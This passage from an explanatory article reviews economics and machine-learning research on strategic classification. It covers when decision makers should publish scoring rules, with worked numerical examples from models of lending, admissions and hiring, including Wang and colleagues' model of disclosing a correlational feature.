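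The college with the raised bar has no such temptation, because once applicants have adapted to a bar of 60, nobody presents a score between 50 and 60 and the college would gain nothing by lowering the bar. The bar of 60 is therefore a Nash outcome as well as the commitment outcome. Every bar from 55 up to 60 is also a Nash outcome. With a bar of 57, for example, the applicants who climbed to exactly 57 had true scores between 47 and 57, and the college is right to accept them because most are qualified. Milli and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions the Nash bars form a range that ends at the commitment bar. In such a case, applicants learn from the published bar which of several stable outcomes to expect, and the college doesn't have to act against its later interest.

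### Hiding the features from the lender

A decision maker that can't trust itself to keep its promise may do better if it never sees the features. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) adds an intermediary to a model much like Frankel and Kartik's but with several features. The intermediary sees the applicant's features, commits to a formula that combines them into one score, and passes only the score to the lender. The applicant knows the formula, and the lender makes the best decision it can from the score. Ball suggests the Fair Isaac Corporation as a rough real example of such an intermediary.

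Having an intermediary weight the features would achieve nothing if there were only one, because a lender that received 0.59 times an applicant's credit utilisation could divide by 0.59 and apply whatever weight it liked. With two or more features, the lender can't tell how much each contributed to a given score, so it can't undo the intermediary's weighting.

But the intermediary can't shrink every weight. The lender takes the score at face value only if it is correct on average. If scores understated the differences between borrowers, the lender would scale those differences back up. In Ball's solution, the intermediary gives some features too little weight, to discourage gaming, and others too much, to keep the score correct on average. When the errors in the features are unrelated, a feature loses more weight if people differ more in their ability to distort it. Frankel and Kartik give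 the example of credit utilisation, which should lose weight relative to length of credit history if it is easier to manipulate.

Ball compares three degrees of commitment under linear rules. The lender's predictions are least accurate when it sees all the features and makes no promises, better when it sees only the score, and best when it can commit in advance to a decision for every set of features. Ball also proves that if applicants' abilities to distort the different features vary independently enough, a lender without commitment can't learn everything about the undistorted features, even with a nonlinear rule.

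Disclosing information to applicants and disclosing it to the decision maker can have opposite effects. Borrowers must know the weights for the intermediary's restraint to discourage gaming, but the lender must not see the features, because it would reweight them.

### Competition among decision makers

So far the lender has been large enough for its own rule to change how people behave. This may be true of Google when websites compete for search rankings, but a small bank is one of many that use the same credit score. If it lowers its weight to 0.590 while other banks stay at 0.682, borrowers will keep gaming the score to get loans from the others. The small bank's loss rises to 0.330, the same as if it had kept the lower weight secret.

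Frankel and Kartik therefore read the fixed point as a prediction for a competitive market. They apply the same argument to colleges, each of which has too few applicants to affect how much students prepare for a shared admissions test. The colleges might all select more accurately if they all gave the test less weight, but each would then want to give it more. A government, or in principle a cartel, could impose the lower weight. A single college would gain very little by publicly committing to it, even if it intended to keep the commitment.

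### Who in effect moves first

A published rule commits the decision maker only until they change it. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order of moves depends on how fast each side adapts. If a spam filter stays in place for months and spammers adjust every week, the filter's owner leads and the spammers respond. If the owner retrains it every few hours, the spammers do better to send the emails that will make the retrained filter most favourable to them. The spammers then lead, even if the owner publishes every version of the filter.

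Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-hailing drivers who logged off together to make the platform's algorithm raise fares, then logged back on once fares had risen.

The decision maker can even be better off as the follower. Zrnic and colleagues prove this for a lender that predicts repayment by linear regression when borrowers can all shift their features by up to some distance B. Suppose B = 2 and the true relationship has strength 1. If the lender commits first, borrowers shift by the full 2, so the lender cuts its weight on the features to 0.2. Its avoidable loss is 0.4, and the borrowers raise their predicted outcome by 0.4. If the borrowers commit first, they shift by only 1 because they know a larger shift would make the lender cut its weight further. The lender then uses a weight of 0.5, and both sides do better: its avoidable loss falls to 0.25 and the borrowers' gain rises to 0.5. In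 simulations with a classifier instead, both sides again did better in many cases when the applicants led, but the difference disappeared when applicants could shift their features only slightly.

But the regression result depends on all borrowers shifting by the same amount and on the lender's formula having no constant term to subtract that shift. Adding a constant would reduce the avoidable loss to zero. The lender in Frankel and Kartik's model has one, and its losses come entirely from differences in gaming ability. Borrowers also have to act as a group to lead in this way. One loan applicant has almost no effect on next year's scoring model, just as one driver who logs off has almost no effect on fares.

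A lender gets the benefits of moving first only if it keeps its rule fixed for longer than applicants take to adapt. If it publishes its weights but revises them every month, applicants who need a year to prepare learn very little about the rule they will face.

### Committing to a standard of evidence

In the models so far, a rule turns an applicant's features into either a yes-or-no decision or an exact amount. Most tests are noisier, and the noise changes which way a decision maker should move its standard. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun (2023), in *Testing under information manipulation*, study a manager who hires candidates whose test results exceed a standard. Fit candidates tend to score higher than unfit ones, and both can improve their chances by preparing, though preparation doesn't make them any fitter. Candidates see the standard before deciding how much to prepare.

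Candidates have no reason to prepare if the standard is so low that everyone passes or so high that nobody does. They prepare most when it is somewhere in between. The manager wants unfit candidates to prepare less and fit ones to prepare more, because preparation by fit candidates makes the two groups easier to tell apart. How the manager should adjust the standard therefore depends on which group responds more strongly and on where the standard would otherwise be.

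If the unfit respond more strongly, the manager should make the standard more extreme, so that preparation is less worthwhile for them. This means lowering an already low standard when most candidates are fit, and raising an already high one when most are unfit. If the fit respond more strongly, the manager should instead move the standard towards the middle, where preparation is most worthwhile. Frankel and Kartik advise giving manipulable data less weight, but there is no equally simple rule for a pass mark, which may need to go up or down.

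When the manager commits to a lower standard than it would otherwise use, both the manager and the candidates gain. Milli and colleagues found no such shared gain because in their model a more accurate rule always meant a higher standard. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun suggest that a low standard may make sense for new drugs with good early evidence, since it reduces the incentive to manipulate later trials. American regulators have approved some such drugs that later trials found to have limited efficacy. These approvals fit the theory, but regulators could also have had other reasons to approve the drugs early, such as pressure from patients.

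The manager can do better still by offering candidates a choice. Those who admit they are unfit get some chance of a job without taking the test, and only those who say they are fit are tested. The unfit then have no reason to prepare. *Test Design Under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) reaches a similar design for applicants who can falsify what a test measures. Its best test sets a standard so high that even qualified applicants must falsify to meet it, like the college's bar of 60. The test also gives unqualified applicants some chance of approval so that they don't falsify as well. Such schemes require a firmer commitment than publishing a pass mark does, because once candidates have admitted they are unfit, the manager will want to break the promise to hire some of them.

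## Features that make applicants better

In the cases so far, applicants who raised a score or passed a test changed what the decision maker saw, but not how well they would perform. Education often changes both. In Andrew Weiss's *A Sorting-cum-Learning Model of Education* (1983), schooling raises workers' output and also separates workers of different ability. A productive signal is an action that takes money or effort and has both of these effects.

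In the earlier example, the job was worth 10 to every applicant, and a useless test of length t cost able applicants 4t and the others 8t. Each of the 50 able applicants brought the employer a profit of 1, and each of the 50 others a loss of 1. Suppose the employer replaces the test with a course that adds t to the profit from anyone who takes it. If the course has length 1.2, everybody takes it, since it costs even the less able only 9.6. Each able recruit is then worth 2.2 to the employer and each of the others 0.2, so hiring them all earns 110 + 10 = 120, whereas a useless test of the same length earned nothing.

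Pooling can therefore be profitable for the employer, even though it doesn't reveal which applicants are able. The length of the course also matters to the employer. Every useless test that separated the applicants earned the employer 50, but a course of length 1.5 earns it 125 and one of length 2.4 earns it 170. Able applicants spend 9.6 on the longer course, which is nearly all that the job is worth to them. Wang and colleagues work out how productive a feature has to be for disclosure to help the decision maker.

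### Which effort a rule can induce

The course was the only way to get the certificate, but applicants can often get a good result either by learning or by cheating. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a published rule can make them choose learning. An applicant has a fixed budget of effort to divide among several activities. If x_j is the effort spent on activity j, and α_ji is the rate at which that activity raises feature i, the value of the feature is

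F_i = f_i(α_1i·x₁ + α_2i·x₂ + …).

The function f_i rises with effort but may flatten out. The decision maker sees the features but not the effort behind them. It publishes a rule that turns the features into a score, and the applicant divides their effort to get the highest score.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's main example, a student's grade depends on a test mark and a homework mark. Suppose an hour of studying raises both marks by 2, an hour of cheating on the test raises the test mark by 3, and an hour of copying raises the homework mark by 3. The table shows how much an hour of each activity adds to the grade.

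| Weight on the test | Studying | Cheating on the test | Copying homework | What the student does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 3 | 0 | Cheats |
| 80% | 2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | Cheats |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Studies |
| 20% | 2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | Copies |

The student studies as long as neither mark counts for more than two-thirds of the grade, because studying raises both marks, even though it is never the quickest way to raise either one alone. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest a review site could use the same idea. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to visit, but better food improves both its rating and its visitor numbers, so the site should balance the two measures.

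If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, no choice of weights would lead the student to study. The student could replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same two marks, and have 12 minutes left to raise them further.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. For activity j, they calculate the least effort on any mix of activities that would raise every feature by at least as much as one unit of j:

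κ_j = min(y₁ + y₂ + …), subject to α_1i·y₁ + α_2i·y₂ + … ≥ α_ji for every feature i, with no y below zero.

If κ_j is below 1, some substitute for j takes less effort, and no rule that rewards higher features can get an applicant to put any effort into j. If κ_j equals 1, a weighted sum of the features can get the applicant to put all their effort into j. In the example, κ for studying is 1 when cheating and copying add 3 an hour and 0.8 when they add 5. The same test works for a combination of activities. The total effort available and the shape of f_i affect which weights are needed, but not whether suitable weights exist.

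A teacher who has chosen balanced weights should want students to know them. A student who wrongly thinks that the test counts for 80 per cent of the grade will cheat, even if the teacher has set the weight at 50. Telling students which two pieces of work count, but not their weights, may not be enough. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy can favour insiders who know how the system works.

Their decision maker knows how effort turns into features and deals with one applicant at a time. A real college's applicants start at different levels, and most may be too far from the cut-off to respond at all.

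### Rules chosen to raise average quality

*Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2020) studies which rule produces the highest average quality among all applicants after they respond to it. The decision maker knows how each attribute affects quality but can see only some of them. The best rule depends on whether the reward rises steadily with the score, as an insurance discount might, or is given in full at a cut-off.

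With a steadily rising reward, everyone has a reason to improve. If the visible features are equally hard to change, the best rule simply weights them in proportion to their effect on quality, however applicants are distributed. With a cut-off, only people just below it respond, because the rest have either passed already or would have to spend more than acceptance is worth. The average gain in quality is then

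(how closely the rule's weights match the true weights) × (the average distance that applicants move, counting zero for those who stay put).

The weights that reflect each feature's true importance may not be the ones that lead applicants to improve most. Suppose quality depends equally on a hidden attribute, a training score and experience. Nobody has done the training, so all training scores are zero. Experience is spread evenly from −10 to 10, and applicants can move up by at most 1 unit. A cut-off that weights training and experience equally reflects their true importance, but few applicants are close enough to respond. If the employer instead sets a cut-off of 1 on training alone, everyone does the training, and average quality rises at least 20 times as much.

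Everybody passes the training cut-off, so it doesn't help the employer find experienced recruits. It would suit an employer with room for everyone, but not one with ten places for a hundred applicants.

### Learning which features are causal

In these examples the decision maker knew what raised quality, but a decision maker may not be able to learn this from records of past applicants. In the first numerical example, the decision maker earned 30 under secrecy, and 2k after publication if k of the 40 bad applicants who acquired the feature became good. The records from before publication would be the same whatever k turned out to be, so the decision maker can't tell from them whether publishing would earn it 0, 80 or something in between.

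Miller and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose two attributes are causally linked, but nobody knows which causes the other. The decision maker wants to improve the first, and people can change only the second. If some rule can bring about improvement, the second attribute must cause the first. A dependable method for designing rules that improve people could therefore be used to find the direction of every causal link, provided that changing a cause can always improve its effect. Data on past applicants generally isn't enough to determine those directions, so no such method can rely on that data alone.

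Decision makers need evidence, rather than intuition, about which features make applicants better. Miller and colleagues mention rewards for punctuality, which seem likely to make workers more productive but apparently did not when researchers checked. The decision maker also has to know how hard each change is for applicants, since that determines whether a rule built on correlational features leads to improvement or to gaming.

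A decision maker can test whether a feature makes applicants better by publishing a rule and observing the results. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) uses the example of an insurer that gives discounts to new drivers who have taken a driving course. The course may make people safer, or careful people may be more likely to take it. If the insurer advertises the discount and more people take the course, their later accidents will help show which is true.

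In Shavit and colleagues' model, applicants change their features in proportion to the weights in the rule. The average outcome is therefore

starting average + w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …,

where w_i is the weight on feature i and g_i is the improvement that one unit of weight on it brings about. This g_i combines how readily people change the feature with how much the change helps. To measure it, the insurer can divide its new customers into groups and reward a different feature in each. If a discount for the course prevents 3 accidents per thousand drivers, and an equal discount for fitting a dashboard camera prevents 1, the best rule of a given overall strength weights the two features 3 to 1. The insurer doesn't need to know in advance why either discount works.

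An insurer would learn nothing about these effects from a secret discount, because nobody would respond to it. Publishing a rule can therefore be a useful experiment even when the first rule turns out to be poor. The experiment may take a long time, though. Insurers see accidents within a year or two, but a mortgage lender might wait much longer for defaults, and it would see them only among the people it accepted.

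Shavit and colleagues distinguish three aims a decision maker could have: improving outcomes, predicting them accurately, and measuring the true effect of each feature. The same rule may not be best for all three. For example, a teacher might care more about whether students learn the material than whether the test ranks them correctly.

### When the decision maker is paid for accuracy

Improvement can raise a decision maker's profit and reduce its accuracy. In the earlier college example, applicants have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, need 50 to be qualified, and can add up to 10 points. Here, we assume that three-quarters of those who add points do so by learning, which also raises their true score, and the rest do so by gaming.

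If the college keeps a bar of 50 secret and nobody responds, it accepts 50 of every 100 applicants and makes no mistakes. If it publishes the bar, the 10 applicants with true scores between 40 and 50 do enough to reach it. On average, 7.5 of them are now qualified and 2.5 are not. If the college gains 1 from each qualified student it accepts and loses 1 from each unqualified one, its payoff rises from 50 to 57.5 − 2.5 = 55, while its accuracy falls from 100 to 97.5 per cent. A college that cared only about accuracy could publish a bar of 60 and again make no mistakes, but then no unqualified applicant would have a reason to learn, and the payoff would return to 50.

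Accuracy can fall even if all the applicants' effort goes into genuine improvement. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) assume in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* that applicants who improve their features become as likely to succeed as people who had those features all along. Consider someone with a 20 per cent chance of success. A rule that rejects them is right 80 per cent of the time. If they study until they reach a cut-off where the chance of success is 50 per cent, the rule accepts them but is right only half the time, because their outcome is harder to predict even though they are a better candidate.

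A decision maker who wants accuracy should therefore set a higher cut-off than if applicants didn't respond to it. The cut-off needn't be as high as if all their effort were gaming, because some applicants who work to reach it do become good. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that, with a single feature, the most accurate cut-off lies between these two levels or at one of them.

Under some conditions, a decision maker can get applicants to improve and also classify them with perfect accuracy. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) studies applicants whose success depends on causal features and on something hidden. Suppose nobody with an income below 20,000 repays a loan, everybody with an income above 40,000 does, and hidden circumstances decide the cases in between. If the lender sets its bar at 40,000, and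 everyone in the uncertain range can and will raise their income to reach it, everyone it accepts will repay and everyone it rejects would have defaulted.

The lender has to ignore correlational features, such as education when it predicts repayment only because it reflects family background. Otherwise some applicants would put effort into earning a diploma that didn't make them any more able to repay. Higher stakes don't harm the income rule, since they only make applicants more willing to earn the required income. In Frankel and Kartik's model, by contrast, higher stakes made scores less informative because none of the extra effort was useful. The result for the income rule requires that every uncertain applicant can reach the bar, which is hard to believe of income. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) also finds a setting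 in which applicants can both game and improve, and a linear rule classifies everyone correctly and qualifies everyone able to improve.

Without such conditions, a decision maker that maximises accuracy may even prefer people to be worse. Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, consider people who choose whether to comply with some standard, such as keeping up with their debts. Complying costs each person a different amount c and tends to raise a noisy score. The decision maker commits to a rule based on the score. If acceptance is worth r, a person complies when

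c ≤ r × (chance of acceptance after complying − chance of acceptance without complying).

A rule that accepts high scores makes the bracket positive and encourages compliance, and accepting low scores does the opposite. In one example, acceptance is worth 4, compliance costs 0.5 on average, and 16 per cent of people would comply without an incentive. The table compares Penn and Patty's two published rules with the most accurate secret rule, assuming that people ignore a secret rule. Each complier accepted adds 1 to profit, and each non-complier accepted subtracts 1.

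| Rule | People who comply | Correct decisions | Profit per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, accepts scores above about 2.17 | 16% | 85% | 1 |
| Published, accepts scores above −0.26 | 91% | 85% | 76 |
| Published, accepts scores below −1.55 | 7% | 87% | −6 |

The most accurate rule accepts only people with very low scores. Classification is hardest when half of the population complies, because the decision maker then has only the noisy score to go on. Rewarding low scores cuts compliance from 16 to 7 per cent, so the decision maker can reject nearly everyone and usually be right. The few people accepted are nearly all non-compliers, but the decision maker has to make these mistakes deliberately to keep compliance low.

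This rule loses money, so no sensible lender would want it. The example does show that accuracy can be a very poor measure of the value of publication. Publishing the ordinary cut-off barely changes accuracy compared with secrecy, but it raises profit from about 1 to 76. Penn and Patty prove that rules which discourage compliance are never optimal if the decision maker prefers a complier to a non-complier whichever decision it makes, and doesn't prefer wrong decisions for both groups. The profit measure in the table meets these conditions, but accuracy fails the first because it counts rejecting a non-complier as a success and rejecting a complier as a failure.

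In Penn and Patty's model, people can also cheat, which is easier than complying and produces a score nearly as good. In one example, the best single cut-off leads 35 per cent of people to cheat. A rule that accepts both high and fairly low scores but rejects those in the middle reduces cheating to 21 per cent and raises accuracy from 61 to 62 per cent. Some people who would have cheated do nothing instead, because a low score may now get them accepted.

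### Applicants who are unsure what will help

A published rule can direct applicants towards useful effort only if they can work out which effort will raise their score. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, study people who are unsure of the weights in the rule, or of how strongly one feature affects another. They choose the cheapest effort that gives them a high enough chance of passing. When the uncertainties about different features are unrelated and all features are equally costly to change, the effort a person spends on feature i is

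e_i = λμ_i / (k₁ + k₂σ_i²).

Here μ_i is how much the person expects a unit of effort on the feature to raise the score, σ_i² is the variance of that estimate, and λ, k₁ and k₂ are positive constants. People put more effort into features they expect to matter and less into features they are unsure about.

Efthymiou and colleagues run a simulation with eight risk factors for heart disease. A doctor would prefer that patients change their diet, exercise, smoking and drinking rather than rely on treatment for diabetes, high blood fats, high blood pressure or obesity. The doctor's rule scores only those four conditions, which the doctor can measure. Patients who know the rule still put a good deal of effort into their habits, because each habit affects several of the conditions.

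As patients become less sure of the weights, they put a larger share of their effort into treating the conditions directly. Diet affects all four conditions, so its effect on the score depends on four uncertain weights, and the variance of that effect is nearly three times as large as for treating a single condition. So the most useful changes can be the riskiest for someone who doesn't know the rule. In this case, publishing the weights would move effort back towards diet and exercise.

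Disclosure could also shift effort toward undesirable features. Efthymiou and colleagues point out that uncertainty about these features discourages people from working on them. A decision maker would therefore gain most by being clear about the features it wants people to improve, and might lose by being as clear about the undesirable ones.

The simulated patients know exactly how habits affect the conditions and are unsure only about the rule. Even in the general model, people always know which features are linked, and Efthymiou and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unreasonable when there are many features. A patient who doesn't know that exercise lowers blood pressure may respond to a published rule on blood pressure by asking for pills, so the doctor would have to explain the link as well as the rule.

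## A hiring model with one causal and one correlational feature

Wang and colleagues model an employer that uses one causal and one correlational feature. All applicants know that the causal feature counts. The employer can keep the correlational feature secret or publish it, and if it does publish, they all copy it. Wang and colleagues find many conditions under which the employer earns more by publishing, even though this seems like the worst possible case for disclosure.

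### Who produces what

The causal feature is education, such as a relevant degree. The correlational feature is something an algorithm has picked out of past data. *Firm Managers May Benefit from Transparency in Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2022), Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the paper, uses the example of wearing glasses.

There are two types of applicant, high and low, and the employer can't observe the type before hiring. The model has seven quantities.

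| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Share of applicants who are high types | 0.5 |
| λ | Share of high types who have the hidden feature (for low types it is 1 − λ) | 0.8 |
| α | Extra output of a high type | 1.5 |
| β | Extra output from the degree | 0.6 |
| R | Wage | 1 |
| C_H | Cost of the degree to a high type | Varies |
| C_L | Cost of the degree to a low type, always above C_H | Varies |

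A worker's output is

W = α (if a high type) + β (if they have the degree),

so a low type without the degree produces nothing. The employer's profit on each recruit is W − R. In the example, a high type brings a profit of 0.5 without the degree and 1.1 with it. A low type brings a loss of 1 without the degree and 0.4 with it.

The employer first decides whether to publish the hidden feature, and applicants learn of the decision. Under secrecy, applicants decide whether to take the degree, and the employer then looks at both features and decides whom to hire. Applicants know that a hidden feature counts and how well it predicts talent, but not what it is, so they can't tell whether they have it. Under publication, the employer names the feature, applicants respond, and the employer then decides whom to hire.

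Wang and colleagues use the Nash outcome in both cases, so the transparent employer gains no advantage from moving first. Applicants gain none under secrecy either, because no single applicant can change the employer's rule.

The preprint came out in 2020, and Wang and colleagues published the paper in *Management Science* in 2023. Wang's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Economics*, includes a revised version. The revision keeps the preprint's map of results but restates the outcomes as perfect Bayesian equilibria, so the employer's beliefs about applicants must also be consistent with how applicants behave. It also adds several extensions, including one in which the employer can commit.

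### Three assumptions about output

The first assumption is β < R < α. A high type is worth the wage even without the degree, and a low type isn't worth it even with the degree.

The second keeps talent's contribution to output within a range:

(θλ + (1 − θ)(1 − λ))R / (θλ) < α < R/θ.

In the example, α must lie between 1.25 and 2. Below 1.25, the hidden feature would be too weak to justify hiring anyone without a degree. Above 2, the employer would hire everybody without looking at any feature.

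The third does the same for the degree:

R − θα < β < R − θ(1 − λ)α / (θ(1 − λ) + (1 − θ)λ).

Here β must lie between 0.25 and 0.7. If everyone had the degree and the hidden feature had become useless, an employer with β below 0.25 would hire nobody. If everyone had the degree and the feature was still secret, an employer with β above 0.7 would hire everyone, whether or not they had the feature.

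### Why a good hidden feature discourages useful effort

Suppose none of 100 applicants has the degree. The hidden feature is present in 40 of the 50 high types and 10 of the 50 low types. An employer that keeps the feature secret hires the 50 applicants who have it and earns 40 × 0.5 − 10 × 1 = 10. It rejects the rest because hiring them would lose 35.

A high type in this situation already has an 80 per cent chance of the job. The degree would make the job certain, which adds only 0.2 to the expected wage, or (1 − λ)R in general, so high types won't take the degree if it costs them more than 0.2. Low types would gain 0.8, or λR in general, because the degree would raise their chance from 20 per cent to 100 per cent.

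Once the employer publishes the hidden correlational feature, all applicants acquire it and it no longer distinguishes between them. An average applicant without a degree would produce 0.75, less than the wage of 1, so the employer hires only people with degrees. The degree is now worth the whole wage to a high type, five times what it was worth before. High types therefore have to compete on the degree, which is the causal feature.

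### Seven combinations of costs

Whether that competition helps the employer depends on what the degree costs each type. Wang and colleagues divide the possible costs into seven regions. In the three N regions, publication doesn't change who takes the degree, and in the four C regions it does. The boundaries are at (1 − λ)R, λR and R, which are 0.2, 0.8 and 1 in the example.

| Region | Cost of the degree | Who takes it under secrecy | Who takes it after publication | Profit per 100 applicants, secret then published |
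|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | C_H above 1 | Nobody | Nobody | 10, then 0 |
| N2 | C_H below 0.2, C_L above 1 | High types | High types | 55, then 55 |
| N3 | C_L below 0.2 | Everybody | Everybody | 40, then 35 |
| C1 | C_H above 0.2, C_L from 0.8 to 1 | Nobody | Everybody | 10, then 35 |
| C2 | C_H above 0.2, C_L below 0.8 | Half of the high types | Everybody | 27.5, then 35 |
| C3 | C_H below 0.2, C_L from 0.2 to 1 | High types and 69% of low types | Everybody | 41.25, then 35 |
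| C4 | C_H from 0.2 to 1, C_L above 1 | Nobody | High types | 10, then 55 |

In the N regions, publishing the hidden feature never helps the employer, and in N1 and N3 it hurts because applicants game the feature. In N1, the degree costs more than the job pays, so the hidden feature is the employer's only source of information, and publishing it makes it uninformative. In N3, the degree is so cheap that everyone has it. An employer that keeps the hidden feature secret hires only applicants who have it and earns 40 × 1.1 − 10 × 0.4 = 40. After publication, the employer can't tell the types apart and hires all 100 applicants. That adds 10 high types and 40 low types it would have rejected, so it earns 5 less. In N2, the degree already separates the types perfectly, so the employer can publish the hidden feature without loss.

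C4 is the best case for disclosure. The degree is too expensive for low types. High types can afford it, but they get it only when the employer publishes its features. The employer then hires all 50 high types and no low types, so its accuracy rises from 80 to 100 per cent. Wang and colleagues mention such gains in predictive power in the abstract of the published article. Of the extra profit of 45 in this example, 15 comes from better sorting and 30 from the recruits' education.

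In C1, both types can afford the degree once it is worth the whole wage, so everyone takes it and the employer hires everyone. The employer's accuracy drops from 80 to 50 per cent, but its profit rises from 10 to 35. Pooling on a productive signal was also profitable in the earlier example of a training course, but that employer had no useful secret to give up, whereas this one gives up a feature that was right four times out of five.

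C3 is different because the high types take the degree anyway. The secret employer hires everyone who has both the degree and the hidden feature, and some of those who have only the degree. Publication brings in the remaining low types, who cause a loss even with degrees. In C2, according to Wang and colleagues, half of the high types take the degree under secrecy and the others rely on the hidden feature. (There is a problem with this secret outcome, which affects their claim that both sides can gain.)

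### How productive the degree has to be

Low types lose the employer money even with degrees, so a rule that leads everyone to take one pays only if the degree adds enough to output. In C1, the published employer earns θα + β − R per applicant, or β − 0.25 in the example. The secret employer earns 0.10. Publication therefore pays when β is above 0.35. The general threshold is

β₁ = θλ(α − R) − (1 − θ)(1 − λ)R + R − θα.

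At β = 0.3, publication in C1 would lower the profit on 100 applicants from 10 to 5. Everyone would behave as before, and the only difference is that applicants would learn less from the degree.

For C2 the threshold is higher, at 0.5 in the example:

β₂ = R − αR(1 − λ) / ((α − R)λ + R(1 − λ)).

In the paper's account of C2, half of the high types and none of the low types have the degree before publication. The employer already profits from the high types' education and from the lack of degrees among low types, so it has more to lose from publication and fewer applicants left to improve.

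In C3, the only people who change what they do are low types, and β would have to exceed

β₃ = R − θ(1 − λ)α / (θ(1 − λ) + (1 − θ)λ),

which is 0.7 here. This is also the upper limit in the third assumption, so publication never pays in C3 within the model.

C4 has no threshold because the employer would gain from publication even if the degree taught nothing. It would earn 50 × 0.5 = 25 from perfectly sorted recruits, compared with 10 under secrecy. The degree would then be a money-burning signal like the useless test, and disclosure would lead high types to use it.

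### When the hidden feature predicts better

An employer does not always have more reason to hide a feature that predicts better. Suppose a degree costs high types 0.15 and low types 1.2. At λ = 0.8, the degree would be worth 0.2 to a high type under secrecy, which is more than it costs, so all the high types get it and the employer earns 55. This is region N2, where publication makes no difference.

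If λ rises to 0.9, a high type without the degree has a 90 per cent chance of the job. Taking the degree adds only 0.1, which is less than it costs, so the high types stop taking it. The employer then has to rely on the hidden feature. It hires 45 high types and 5 low ones, none with degrees, and earns 22.5 − 5 = 17.5. Its profit has fallen by more than two-thirds even though its algorithm has improved. Publishing the feature would bring the profit back to 55.

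A larger λ moves employers from N2 into C4 in this way. It also widens the range of costs covered by C1 and C2 together, and the added range again includes cases where high types used to take the degree. C2 and C4 grow with λ, as Wang states, but C1, which Wang says also grows, shrinks once λ passes two-thirds because part of it becomes C2.

Within C1 and C2, however, an employer gives up more by publishing a more accurate hidden feature. Raising λ from 0.8 to 0.9 increases β₁ from 0.35 to 0.425 and β₂ from 0.5 to about 0.73, so an employer in C1 needs a more useful degree than before to justify publishing. An employer therefore can't decide whether to disclose its hidden feature from the feature's accuracy alone. It also has to know whether that accuracy keeps good applicants from investing.

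The mix of applicants matters less. If 60 per cent were high types instead of 50, β₁ would fall from 0.35 to 0.26, because publication would let in fewer low types. The threshold in C2 wouldn't change, because the gain from having everyone educated would shrink in proportion to the number of low types let in.

### Grades that weaken a costly signal

Brendan Daley and Brett Green described a similar effect in *Market Signaling with Grades* (2014). In their model, as Wang summarises it, a student can send a costly signal, such as completing a joint degree, or rely on grades, which reflect ability imperfectly. When grades are informative, able students are less eager to send the costly signal because their grades already show their ability. Weaker students become more eager to send it because it draws attention away from their grades. It is therefore harder to sustain a separation between able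 and weaker students based on the costly signal.

The hidden feature plays the same role as grades in the hiring model. With λ at 0.8, the degree is worth 0.2 to high types and 0.8 to low types, so high types have less reason to get it even though they can do so more easily. The cost of the degree satisfies single crossing, but the hidden feature makes the benefit larger for low types.

Students can't manipulate their grades in Daley and Green's model, so grades would stay informative even if students were told that employers read transcripts. Wang and colleagues' employer can make its second signal uninformative by publishing it. Frankel and Kartik's lender reduces a feature's weight so that people will game it less. In Wang and colleagues' model, everyone games the published feature as much as possible, and the employer benefits because high types then have to prove themselves by other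 means.

The employer might get the same benefit without telling applicants what the feature is. If it deleted the feature from its data and convinced applicants that it had done so, high types would have the same reason to take the degree. If it only promised not to use the feature, it would be tempted to break its word in C1, where the feature could still help it choose among 100 people with degrees. Publishing the feature removes this temptation, because the feature no longer distinguishes applicants once everyone has copied it. Publication is therefore useful in this model mainly because it convinces applicants that the employer can't use the feature.

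### What applicants gain and lose

Applicants' surplus is the wages they receive minus what they spend on degrees. Whether it rises or falls depends only on the region, but the size of the change varies with the exact costs. The table uses one pair of costs from each region. For C2, it uses the secret outcome given in the paper.

| Region | C_H and C_L | Applicants' surplus per 100, secret then published | Change in profit |
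|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 1.2 and 1.5 | 50, then 0 | −10 |
| N2 | 0.1 and 1.2 | 45, then 45 | 0 |
| N3 | 0.1 and 0.15 | 37.5, then 87.5 | −5 |
| C1 | 0.5 and 0.9 | 50, then 30 | +25 |
| C2 | 0.3 and 0.5 | 43.75, then 60 | +7.5 |
| C3 | 0.1 and 0.5 | 38.75, then 70 | −6.25 |
| C4 | 0.5 and 1.2 | 50, then 25 | +45 |

The employer's and applicants' interests mostly conflict. Applicants gain in N3 and C3 because the employer can no longer tell them apart and hires them all, and the employer loses for the same reason. In C4, low types lose the jobs they used to get by luck, and high types must pay for a degree to get jobs that most of them would have gotten anyway.

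In C1, every applicant gets the job after publication, compared with half of them before, yet both types are worse off. A high type used to have an 80 per cent chance of a wage of 1 without paying for a degree, and now gets that wage for certain but pays 0.5 for the degree. A low type's surplus falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Applicants can lose more than the employer gains. If the degree costs high types 0.8 and low types 0.95, applicants' surplus falls by 37.5 and the employer's profit rises by 25.

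Wang and colleagues conclude that a legal right to an explanation may not help the people it is meant to protect. In this model, publication doesn't help applicants when degrees are expensive. When degrees are cheap, it makes applicants better off and the employer worse off, as supporters of such laws would expect.

### Can both sides gain?

C2 is the only region where Wang and colleagues find that disclosure can help both sides. When β is above β₂, the employer gains from a better-educated workforce, and the degree is cheap enough that applicants gain too.

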